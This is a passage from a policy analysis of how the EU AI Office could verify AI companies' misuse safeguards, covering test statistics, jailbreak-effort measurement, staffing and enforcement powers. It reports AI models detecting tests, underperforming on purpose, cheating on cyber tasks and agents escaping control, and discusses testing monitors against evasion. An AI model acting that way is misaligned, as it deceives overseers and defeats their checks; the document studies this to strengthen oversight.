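| Robustness | Records of how long skilled testers attacked and what they obtained | A reliable way past the filter, found with no more effort than a real attacker would spend |
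| Comparison | The same test on other safeguards | An available safeguard that stops more misuse and blocks no more harmless requests |

Appendix 3.1 adds three requirements for the quality of these tests. One is *internal validity*, which means that the result is accurate for the test itself. The Code's glossary gives examples such as large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, scorers who don't know which answer they are supposed to favour, and close inspection of the outputs. If 2% of the outputs are failures, five random samples (the minimum in a Model Report) will contain none of them 90% of the time. An official would have to read 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

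*External validity* means that the result is a fair guide to what happens outside the test. A company can support a claim of external validity by documenting how its test differs from real use. For a biology filter, the test requests should resemble what someone planning an attack would ask over several weeks, including routine questions about equipment and supplies. A list of the most alarming questions staff could think of would be a poor substitute, because those are probably the easiest to block.

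*Reproducibility* means that other people can get the same result. A company can show this by securely giving the AI Office its test data, code and methods. Results are harder to reproduce for safeguards than for most software because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A company that learns of a successful attack will also normally fix the weakness, and the Office then can't repeat the attack unless the company has kept the old version.

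### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose experts write 3,000 harmful requests, 2,700 in English and 300 in Maltese. The filter blocks all the English requests but misses 27 of the Maltese ones. The company can truthfully report that it blocked 99.1% of the requests, but the miss rate in Maltese is 9%, and an attacker who discovers this can write requests in Maltese.

The perfect score in English is also compatible with a small miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, about 3/n. This upper bound is 1% for 300 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. The 2,700 English requests therefore support a claim that the filter misses no more than about 0.11% of requests like these.

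The testers also send 2,000 harmless biology questions, and the filter blocks 60 of them, or 3%. Without this second count, a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

If a safeguard has a miss rate of 0.1%, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Someone with a script could make that many tries in a day if nobody suspended the account.

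Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attackers look at what the filter blocked and change their next attempt, so the hundredth try may have a much better chance than the first. Once something works, they can reuse or share it, so a second success takes almost no effort. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because a thousand near-copies of one bad attempt count for little more than a single attempt. The 3/n bound applies only to the kinds of attempts the testers made, and a determined attacker will look for other kinds.

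### Measuring effort instead of failure rates

A determined attacker may get past a safeguard eventually, so a test is often more useful if it measures how much work that takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each member of a red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour. It scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

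Account bans would keep interrupting such a test, so the developer measures their effect separately. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells the tester and adds time to their score, but lets them keep the account. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

The next step is to work out whether the delay is long enough to matter. If an attacker needs r answers and can get Q a day from an unprotected model, the work takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past them for all r answers.

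To continue with invented numbers, an attacker who needs 200 answers and gets ten a day will finish in 20 days if there are no safeguards. If safeguards add an hour to each answer, the project takes another 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days, for a total of 45 days. But if the attacker spends 40 hours, or five working days, finding a universal jailbreak and then gets every answer without further delay, the total is only 25 days, a quarter longer than with no safeguards.

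Clymer and colleagues estimate risk from the delay by asking experts how long would-be attackers would persist. The expected harm is a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the number of attempts in a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model to find the model's contribution.

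The model's inputs are largely guesswork, and the paper calls it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also treats each attempt as independent, although one published jailbreak could help many attackers at once. It works badly where a handful of answers is enough to cause serious harm. It would be useful to the AI Office mainly because it makes a company commit to a number. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) similarly argues that developers need thresholds for safeguard strength if test results are to guide release decisions. An official can conclude little from a finding that testers needed 30 hours until the company has said whether 30 hours is enough.

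### Comparing one company's safeguards with another's

A provider can test its own filter freely, but it rarely has access to a competitor's for comparison. Attacking the competitor's public product would show only the combined effect of all its safeguards, and the competitor might close the provider's account. Companies therefore tend to compare a new model with their own previous one.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Measuring both is a good way to compare two models, because otherwise a model could look safer just by refusing more of everything. OpenAI also checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to see whether old weaknesses have returned. These tests don't show whether Astra's safeguards are better than Anthropic's or Google's.

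A regulator could test several companies' models with the same protocol, but the test would need to be fairly large. Suppose 3 of 300 attacks get past one filter and 9 of 300 get past another. The second filter's observed failure rate is three times as high, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the filters were equally good. If the results were 30 of 3,000 and 90 of 3,000, chance would not plausibly explain the gap.

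The models also have to be comparable, because when a filter fails, a weak model may give a useless answer where a strong one gives a dangerous answer. A company that has already seen the test attacks has an advantage. A filter that beats every competitor's is not necessarily state of the art, since a university may have published a better one.

Whether the AI Act allows such a comparison depends first on which of the two grounds for an evaluation in Article 92 the Office uses. On the compliance ground, the Office would have to justify testing each company separately, and wanting a result to compare with a competitor's probably isn't a good enough reason. The systemic-risk ground fits better, because if the Office wants to know how well the most advanced models resist biological misuse, it has an obvious reason to test several of them in the same way.

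Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that it obtains. Officials should still be able to compare two sets of results inside the Office, but using the comparison is harder. If they tell one company that another's filter lasted ten times as long, they reveal something about the second company's product. Leaving out the name may not help much when there are so few providers in this class. The Office could tell the company only its own score and the level it should have reached, but the company could fairly object that it can't check that level.

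A less contentious route would be for signatories to agree on one protocol, run it on their own models and send the results to the Office. Recital (e) of the Code recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. The Office would then have comparable figures without any company having to give its filter to a rival. Each company would still be testing its own models, so the Office would want to repeat at least some of the tests.

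### How much effort safeguards have withstood

The most informative public data come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI's experts pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak must reliably produce forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They found one in every system they tested.

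In its best-known comparison, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

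The improvement is real, but it comes from only two tests, and AISI doesn't name the systems. Its other results are much less even. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of AISI's red team, reports that recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak. The time varied even more by subject. One model withstood attacks for around five hours on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harmful request. That 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the improvement the government celebrated.

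For the AI Office, this means that an impressive test of a company's biology filter says little about its safeguards against cyberattacks or manipulation.

The Office also can't assume that a more capable model is safer. AISI and the company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked many models. The two organisations then compared each model's resistance with its score on a science benchmark. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

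Seven hours is also far below the thousands of hours specified in METR's example Framework, although METR set that figure for models that could help non-experts build weapons.

Time is a rough measure, as Davies admits. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. It also warns that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it. But attackers may soon not need experts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, hours of human effort matter less than the cost of computing and the number of queries a company allows before it reacts.

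Other published numbers are harder to use. AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that a study with Gray Swan on AI agents found 62,000. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell whether 62,000 is many or few.

The figures for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are worse, and AISI's experts broke their safeguards very quickly. Instead of relying on refusals and filters, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI found that this method worked well for open-weight protein models and was selective, but that the protection might not survive further training. A company that relies on it should therefore show the AI Office results from fine-tuning tests too.

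All the effort figures concern misuse by people, so they don't carry over easily to loss of control, where the model itself tries to get past the safeguard. In that case, a tester has to check whether the company's monitors detect a model that misbehaves and tries to hide it. By July 2026, AISI was testing frontier companies' internal monitors in this way.

### How a test can mislead

A filter may survive a test only because the testers were unskilled. The Code suggests qualifications for testers, such as a PhD or three years' work in a relevant field, but an excellent virologist may never have tried to jailbreak anything. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are on average more competent than the people the filter has to stop, have at least the same resources, and earn a lot of money for succeeding. The testers also shouldn't own shares in the company. An official could check the testers'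 skill by having them attack an older safeguard that others have already broken. If they can't break that one either, their failure against the new filter is very little evidence that it works.

Automated testers also need enough resources. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing power changes how capable it appears. The finding is about capability tests, but an automated attacker with little computing power would probably also make a filter look stronger than it is.

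The tested version may also differ from the one customers use, for instance if the company sets the filter more strictly for the test. Testing a less protected version, as OpenAI did in its Astra jailbreak tests, is at least cautious. But if the test version is better protected than the product, the result gives no reassurance about the product. The Office could check for this by sending a few hundred of the test requests through an ordinary customer account and comparing how many the filter blocks in each version.

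A model might also detect that it is being tested. It might then refuse more strictly than it would with a real customer, which would make its refusal training look more effective than it is. Or it might perform below its real ability on a test for dangerous capabilities, and the company would then conclude that the model needs only light safeguards. This is less of a concern with a separate filter that only classifies text, because the filter has no obvious way to behave differently for testers.

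AISI found in 2025 that models can deliberately underperform when told to, but it had not caught any doing so spontaneously. Its detection methods became less accurate when it moved to a larger model and a more complex task. In April 2026, it described how an AI agent in a closed test environment worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its staff. Such an agent could presumably also work out that it is being tested.

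Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons not to worry about this in their example. A model is unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices to build biological weapons, and models in May 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass testing. The first reason still seems sound, but the second is weaker now that OpenAI has found that Astra could underperform without detection when told to. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of Astra concealing its reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text, so reading the chain of thought may still catch some cases.

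Models can also distort a test by cheating. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around them. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These tasks tested ability, but the same thing could happen if the Office used an AI agent to attack a filter. The agent might find the expected answer in the test files, and an automatic scorer would record a successful attack, so someone has to read the transcripts.

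Finally, test results go out of date. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, so a test from the spring may describe defences that no longer exist. AISI's effort figures only cover models released up to October 2025. An update can also weaken a safeguard by accident. AISI said in 2024 that new tools, access to fine-tuning and newly discovered ways around safeguards could be reasons to test a model again.

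A company that fixes the one jailbreak its testers found still has not shown that its original safeguard claim is true. Repeating the same attack can only show that the fix works, so the testers need time to look for another jailbreak.

How often to repeat a test depends on how quickly a failure could lead to harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all of a model's safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable level. A company that could respond within one month would have acted in time, but the Code's routine six-monthly updates could have come too late.

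## Whether the AI Office has the people to test claims

A proper test of one company's filter can take several skilled people weeks. The AI Office unit that supervises the most advanced models has about 40 people, who also have to read Model Reports, question companies and follow up incidents. The Office can pay outsiders to run a test, but it still needs staff who can choose them well, tell them what to attack and recognise a poor result. National authorities can't take over the work because the Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

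### Staff numbers

The best official figures come from Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, given between May and August 2026. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

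Journalists reported slightly fewer people in the unit when the enforcement powers began. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave 36 on 28 July. A few days later, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gave 37. In late September, the New York Times put the number at about 40, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. People may have left and joined between reports, or the sources may have counted temporary staff differently.

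The Regulation and Compliance unit also works on enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units together had 71 people at the start of August. That is about half of the Office's total staff, which a Commission official put at roughly 145 in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The Office's other four units include one for excellence in AI and robotics, so the total is a poor guide to how many people could check a safeguard.

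The AI Safety unit has about four people for each of the ten or so companies that received the Commission's safety questions in August. That is roughly one person per company for each of the Code's four specified risks, but only if the unit's managers and assistants also test models.

### Hiring and money

In July 2026 the Commission advertised about 40 more enforcement jobs in these two units. It took applications until 8 September and expects to fill the jobs during 2027, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies, but given these dates, they were probably not new staff ready to start in August.

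Even the 40 jobs are uncertain, because they depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget from 2028, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the hiring. The jobs are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technology specialists, and the call doesn't break down the 40 by role. Some of the specialist profiles fit the task well, since they include jailbreaking, the security of model weights and expertise in each of the four risks. The listed tasks include running model evaluations, so the Office evidently wants to do some of its own testing.

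In September 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160, but by August 2026 it had only about 145. Departures may explain part of the gap.

Pay is one reason the Office has trouble hiring technical staff. Its job advertisements at the time offered salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax. Transformer calls this decent by academic standards, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Commission also wants a balance of nationalities among its staff.

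The formal conditions further limit who can apply. Applicants for the 2027 jobs must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass an EU selection test. Those hired get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. A jailbreaking expert with a permanent job in London or San Francisco would need a strong reason to accept these terms. Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs to offer competitive pay and secure contracts, according to tportal.

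The AI Safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. Some of the unit's staff have had that experience. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AISI. Wout Schellaert, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 but has since left. Transformer also found that at least two people had moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. The unit has only 40 people, so losing even a few testers could leave it with nobody who can judge a contractor's work.

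### The scientific panel and other outside help

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. It could formally begin work on 2 August 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), but it did not meet until the summer of 2026. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reports that members serve two-year terms from early June 2026 and advise on matters such as evaluation methods and which models belong in the top class.

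The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a systemic risk. Suppose university researchers publish a universal jailbreak for a leading model, and the company insists that its other safeguards make it harmless. The panel could study the evidence and send an alert, and the Office could then evaluate the model. An alert doesn't oblige the Office to act, but the Office would struggle to explain why it ignored a warning from its own experts.

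The panel depends on the Office for confidential evidence, because it can only ask the Commission to request a company's documents. Its members must declare their interests, but declaring a conflict doesn't remove it. One member, Yoshua Bengio, helped draft the Code's safety chapter, which helps him explain what the drafters meant by "appropriate" but may make it harder for him to judge whether the word was a good choice.

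Virkkunen called the panel together on 9 October to discuss the year's incidents. According to Punto Informatico, she mentioned agents that had escaped the control of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators. Punto Informatico also reports that the Commission's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the panel's advice. If that refers to the August requests, the panel must have given it well before this meeting.

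The AI Office also has a chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, whose appointment Politis reported around the start of August 2026. Applications for lead scientific adviser, a role that includes evaluating general-purpose models, had closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant nine months later. A good adviser can stop the Office from running a badly designed test, but can't single-handedly test ten companies' filters by attacking them.

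For cybersecurity, the Office can turn to ENISA, which supports the Commission department that houses the Office. ENISA can't help much with a biology filter, and the Office's own technical staff also lean towards cybersecurity. The Office therefore probably needs outside experts most for biology.

The Office already works with external evaluators. The Next Web reported in July that both the evaluators and the Office had struggled for months to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Mythos. The Commission's powers should make access easier, but they don't increase the number of good evaluators. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of people qualified to assess these models as even thinner than the Office's own staff.

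The companies draw on the same pool of testers. Anthropic had METR test Opus 5.5 before release, and METR would be an obvious candidate to test it for the Commission. If the Commission turns away everyone who has recently worked for a provider, it loses many of the people who know how to break safeguards. But the testers it accepts may have a conflict of interest if they want the company to invite them back.

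Evaluators also need a secure place to work. Virkkunen's list of incidents included some involving organisations that test models, so the Office can't assume that a contractor skilled at provoking dangerous behaviour can also contain it.

### How many people would be enough

Pour Demain found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget appear inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. According to Christoph, it recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has about 145 staff in total, most of whom do other work. Even if the Commission fills all 40 new jobs and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have 111 people, some of whom deal with other parts of the Act.

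Christoph doesn't explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so the number is best read as an informed opinion. Other estimates are similar. In December 2024, when the Office had about 85 staff and only about 30 of them worked on the Act, the German MEP Axel Voss asked for more than 200 people to implement it. Dagens PS writes that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, the same number as Pour Demain's. These critics may be repeating one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

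The European Commission wrote before August 2026 that the AI Office had "established the structures and competencies needed for using enforcement powers". This was fair for document requests, since the Office sent its first ones within weeks, but a jailbreak test is a different kind of work. Five MEPs from several political groups had complained in May that the Office's resources did not match the scale and complexity of its tasks. The Commission presumably also thinks the present team is too small, since its July recruitment call sought people to strengthen enforcement.

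The workload depends on how many models the Office tries to cover. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. This is sensible for a unit of 40. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS against spending everything on cybersecurity and loss of control because they make headlines. The Office could follow both pieces of advice by testing a few companies on all four risks, but most of the tests would have to be quick.

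The Office's job is also growing. Since the amendments of July 2026, it has supervised AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines, so the Office now oversees ChatGPT as well as the model it runs on. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported, probably in late 2025, that the Office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out AI products. The Office may therefore assign new staff to these tasks before it tests more models.

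One advantage of the extra duties is that officials who examine a developer's chatbot will learn how its safeguard filters work in practice. They can share this with the people who read the Model Report, if the rules on confidentiality and on how the information may be used allow it.

New models also arrive faster than a small team can test them. OpenAI published its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the Office had started evaluating Astra that day and taken the Code's benchmark of 20 business days, it would have finished around the end of the month. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the Office would then have had to choose between checking OpenAI's fixes and starting on Anthropic's model.

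### Legal power or technical skill

The UK's AISI has the skills to test claims but lacks the AI Office's powers. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. If just over half of the 40 people in the AI Office's AI Safety unit are technical, AISI had about four times as many technical staff a year earlier. AISI's staff can also spend more of their time on tests because they don't have to enforce a law.

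AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, a figure Transformer gives using data from the Center for Future Generations. The British government deliberately spared AISI much of the usual bureaucracy. It can pay more than the civil service normally does and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

AISI can test models before release only if the company agrees, yet it found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Legal powers alone would not have produced that result. If the Office demanded access but sent a weak team, the company could cite the failed attack as proof that its filter works.

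Skilled staff can also make better use of the legal power, because someone who has never attacked a filter may not know to ask for the logs that show which layer stopped a prompt.

Legal power matters most when a company doesn't want a test. A developer with poor safeguards has the least reason to invite AISI in, and an invited tester may have to accept a version or schedule that suits the company. Voluntary access can also be slow, as ENISA found with Mythos, and AISI can't order anyone to fix a weakness. The Commission can fill some of its skill gaps by appointing experts, but hiring more people wouldn't give AISI legal power.

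Testing capacity matters more than legal power when a company cooperates, but the AI Office must first be able to compel a company that refuses. It has had that power since August 2026, so its bigger shortage is people. It can draft a demand for access in weeks, but hiring a testing team takes much longer. Borrowing expertise would be quicker. According to Uuk, Virkkunen called in the autumn for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. AISI could share its methods fairly easily, though its agreements with companies may prevent it from sharing results.

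### What the Office could test now

The Office does not publish a list of the tests it can run, so the following division is a judgement based on its staff, its powers and the tests described earlier.

| Safeguard | Test itself | Contract out | Take largely on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Known jailbreaks, in many languages | New jailbreaks; further training to remove refusals | Resistance to methods nobody has tried |
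| Filters on prompts and answers | Coverage and wrongly blocked requests | Long attacks by jailbreakers and biologists | How the layers work together, if the company withholds the filter |
| Identity checks and account bans | Simple misuse from test accounts | Organised attempts to get around the checks | How the company treats real suspects |
| Security of the weights | Comparison of records with the Code's measures | Attempts to break in | Insiders, and thefts nobody has noticed |
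| Monitors that watch the model | Review of logs and incident reports | Tests in which the model tries to evade them | Misbehaviour that leaves no trace |

Refusals and filters are the easiest safeguards to test because a tester only has to send text. A few engineers with ordinary accounts could try published jailbreaks and count how many harmless questions the filter blocks. The Commission also employs translators for all 24 official EU languages, so it could find safeguards that fail in Maltese more easily than many companies could.

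The Office probably can't run a long attack on a biology filter by itself yet. It would need biologists who can tell whether the model's answers are dangerous, and people who are as good at jailbreaking as AISI's experts.

Downloadable models are easier to test in one respect, because the Office can get the weights without anyone's permission. Testers could then measure how much further training it takes to remove the refusals. But Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Retraining a model that large takes skill and expensive hardware, so the Office would probably hire someone who has both.

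For account checks, the Office could open test accounts and see how long the company takes to react. It would have to keep the accounts secret from the company, and a handful of them wouldn't show how the company handles a large customer it doesn't want to lose. The Office might learn more about that from complaints and whistleblowers.

Security is probably the easiest area to contract out, because many firms that test computer systems by breaking into them have never worked on AI models and so are less likely to depend on the few large developers for business. The Office's cybersecurity staff should also be able to judge their work. But a failed break-in during an agreed test is weak evidence that an employee couldn't copy the model's weights, and the developer may not know if someone already has.

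Monitors for misbehaving models are the hardest safeguards to test. A tester has to make the model try to deceive its monitor, in an environment it can't escape, and few people outside the companies have done this. AISI has, so the Office would benefit from its experience. Contractors could repeat the tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. But the Office would depend mainly on the company's logs to learn what a model does unprompted during ordinary work inside the company, and those logs come from the monitors the Office is trying to check.

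## Orders, fines and the provider's defence

If a test shows that a company's biology filter lets through requests the company claimed it blocks, the simplest outcome is that the company fixes the filter. The Commission needs its formal powers when the company disputes the result, delays the fix or decides that a stricter filter would inconvenience too many customers. The Commission can then demand changes under Article 93 of the AI Act, fine the company under Article 101, or do both.

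### What the Commission can order

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text as of July 2026, the Commission may "request" measures from a provider where this is "necessary and appropriate". The word is milder than the power, because a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine. The Commission can ask a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the Act;
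- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The power to demand compliance under Article 93 is of little use against a bad safeguard. It covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The duties to test a model and mitigate its systemic risks are in Article 55, which Article 93 doesn't mention. The omission may be an oversight, but a company could still cite it to refuse a request to fix a safeguard.

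The Commission therefore has to evaluate the model before it can order a better filter. It can't rely on documents alone, even if the company's own tests show that the current filter fails. This makes the shortage of testers more serious, because the Commission can't order a better filter if the Office can't run or commission a proper test.

Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model. Read literally, it would let the Commission use a company's documents to take a model off the market but not to order a smaller fix. A court would probably reject a withdrawal as unnecessary if a new filter would solve the problem. But the Commission could ask for a mild restriction, such as limiting advanced biology features to vetted researchers until the filter works. Such restrictions may be the most practical use of Article 93 while the Office has so few testers.

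Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on the company's servers, since the company can stop serving EU customers. If people have already downloaded the weights, the company can take down its own copy but can't get the downloaded copies back.

Article 94 indirectly gives the provider a hearing, which Article 93 does not. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, the provision extends the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product checks to model providers. That regulation requires authorities to give reasons and normally to let a company respond before they act.

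The Commission can also settle with a provider of one of the most advanced models. If the provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can change its behaviour and avoid a formal finding that it broke the rules.

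If the company promises to test its filter in all 24 official EU languages every three months, the Commission can check that much more easily than whether the filter is "appropriate". A promise to "strengthen multilingual safeguards" would be nearly as vague as the original duty, and the Commission would have dropped its case in exchange. If a company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine the company for the broken promise alone, because Article 101 refers to measures the Commission requested, but the company offered the commitments itself.

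The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears to have broken the law on a first look at the evidence. The obvious case would be a universal jailbreak that makes a newly released model give usable instructions for growing a pathogen.

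A provider might challenge the interim powers themselves. The Act authorises the Commission to write rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but Articles 92 and 101 don't mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that it can already restrict a model under Article 93. It would be wise to make a request under that article whenever it imposes an interim measure, because Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as grounds for a fine.

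### How large a fine can be

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

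The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore sets the cap for providers with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory have to pay 15% of it. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

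The same cap applies to all four grounds. Under *Article 99*, the Act's lower cap for misleading information, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, applies only to answers given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk products. It does not cover a model provider that misleads the Commission, so Christoph is mistaken in reporting a lower maximum for such cases.

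"Preceding" presumably refers to the year before the Commission's decision. If so, a fast-growing company faces a higher cap on its fine the longer the case lasts. If its turnover rises from €20 billion to €60 billion during the case, the cap rises from €600 million to €1.8 billion.

For any company with more than €500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue (3% of 365). A company might risk a fine that large rather than withdraw its best model for several months. Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally grow until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them and explicitly authorises only fines. A large company may therefore worry more about having to withdraw a model than about the fine.

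The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice, though Article 101 doesn't specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. Signing the Code will presumably lower a fine in most cases, since the Commission wants companies to sign. But if a signatory promised to test its filter against fine-tuning attacks and never did, its signature makes negligence easier to prove, because it can hardly claim that it didn't know such tests were needed.

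### Two routes to a fine

Breaking the Code isn't one of the four grounds for a fine. If a company exaggerates in its Model Report, the Commission has to connect the exaggeration to a duty in the Act, usually one of the four in Article 55. Some invented examples show how this could work.

| Claim in the Model Report | What the Office finds | Duty at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers tested the filter | The company only ran an old set of questions | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing |
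| The filter makes the biological risk acceptable | Testers find an easy universal jailbreak | Assess and mitigate systemic risk |
| The model has caused no serious incident | Staff recorded one and didn't report it | Report serious incidents |
| Only 20 employees can copy the weights | 2,000 employees can | Secure the model |

An exaggerated claim can also have no legal consequences. Suppose a company reports that its filter blocks 99.9% of attacks when the real figure is 99%, which is enough for the model. The company has broken its commitment under the Code to report accurately, but it may still have met its duty to mitigate the risk. The Commission would then have no obvious basis for a fine under Article 55.

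The Commission would have a stronger case if the company had given the false figure in answer to a formal request. It would need to show only that the answer was wrong and that the company was at least negligent, not that the filter was dangerous. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that giving misleading answers is "finable on its own". A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but under the European Commission's *Article 91* the company remains fully responsible for what they send.

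It seems safer to read Article 101's fine for misleading information as covering replies to Article 91 requests, but not the Model Report. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that failed to comply with an Article 91 request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Taken alone, the last part might cover anything a company sends. But Article 91 requires each request to warn of fines for misleading information, which suggests that the fine applies only to replies to those requests. A signatory sends its Model Report under the Code and gets no such warning.

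The Office can avoid this problem fairly easily by sending a formal request that asks the company to confirm the relevant figures in its Model Report and correct any that are wrong. The company then risks a fine if it repeats a false figure in its answer, and the Office can use any corrections to decide what to investigate.

| | Breach of Article 55 | Misleading answer under Article 91 |
|---|---|---|
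| What the Commission must show | The company failed in a duty, such as mitigating a systemic risk | The answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
| State of mind | Intent or negligence | Intent or negligence |
| Most useful evidence | A test of the safeguard, and records of what the company knew | The answer, and an internal document that contradicts it |
| Main difficulty | Agreeing on how good the safeguard had to be | Asking a question precise enough to have a false answer |

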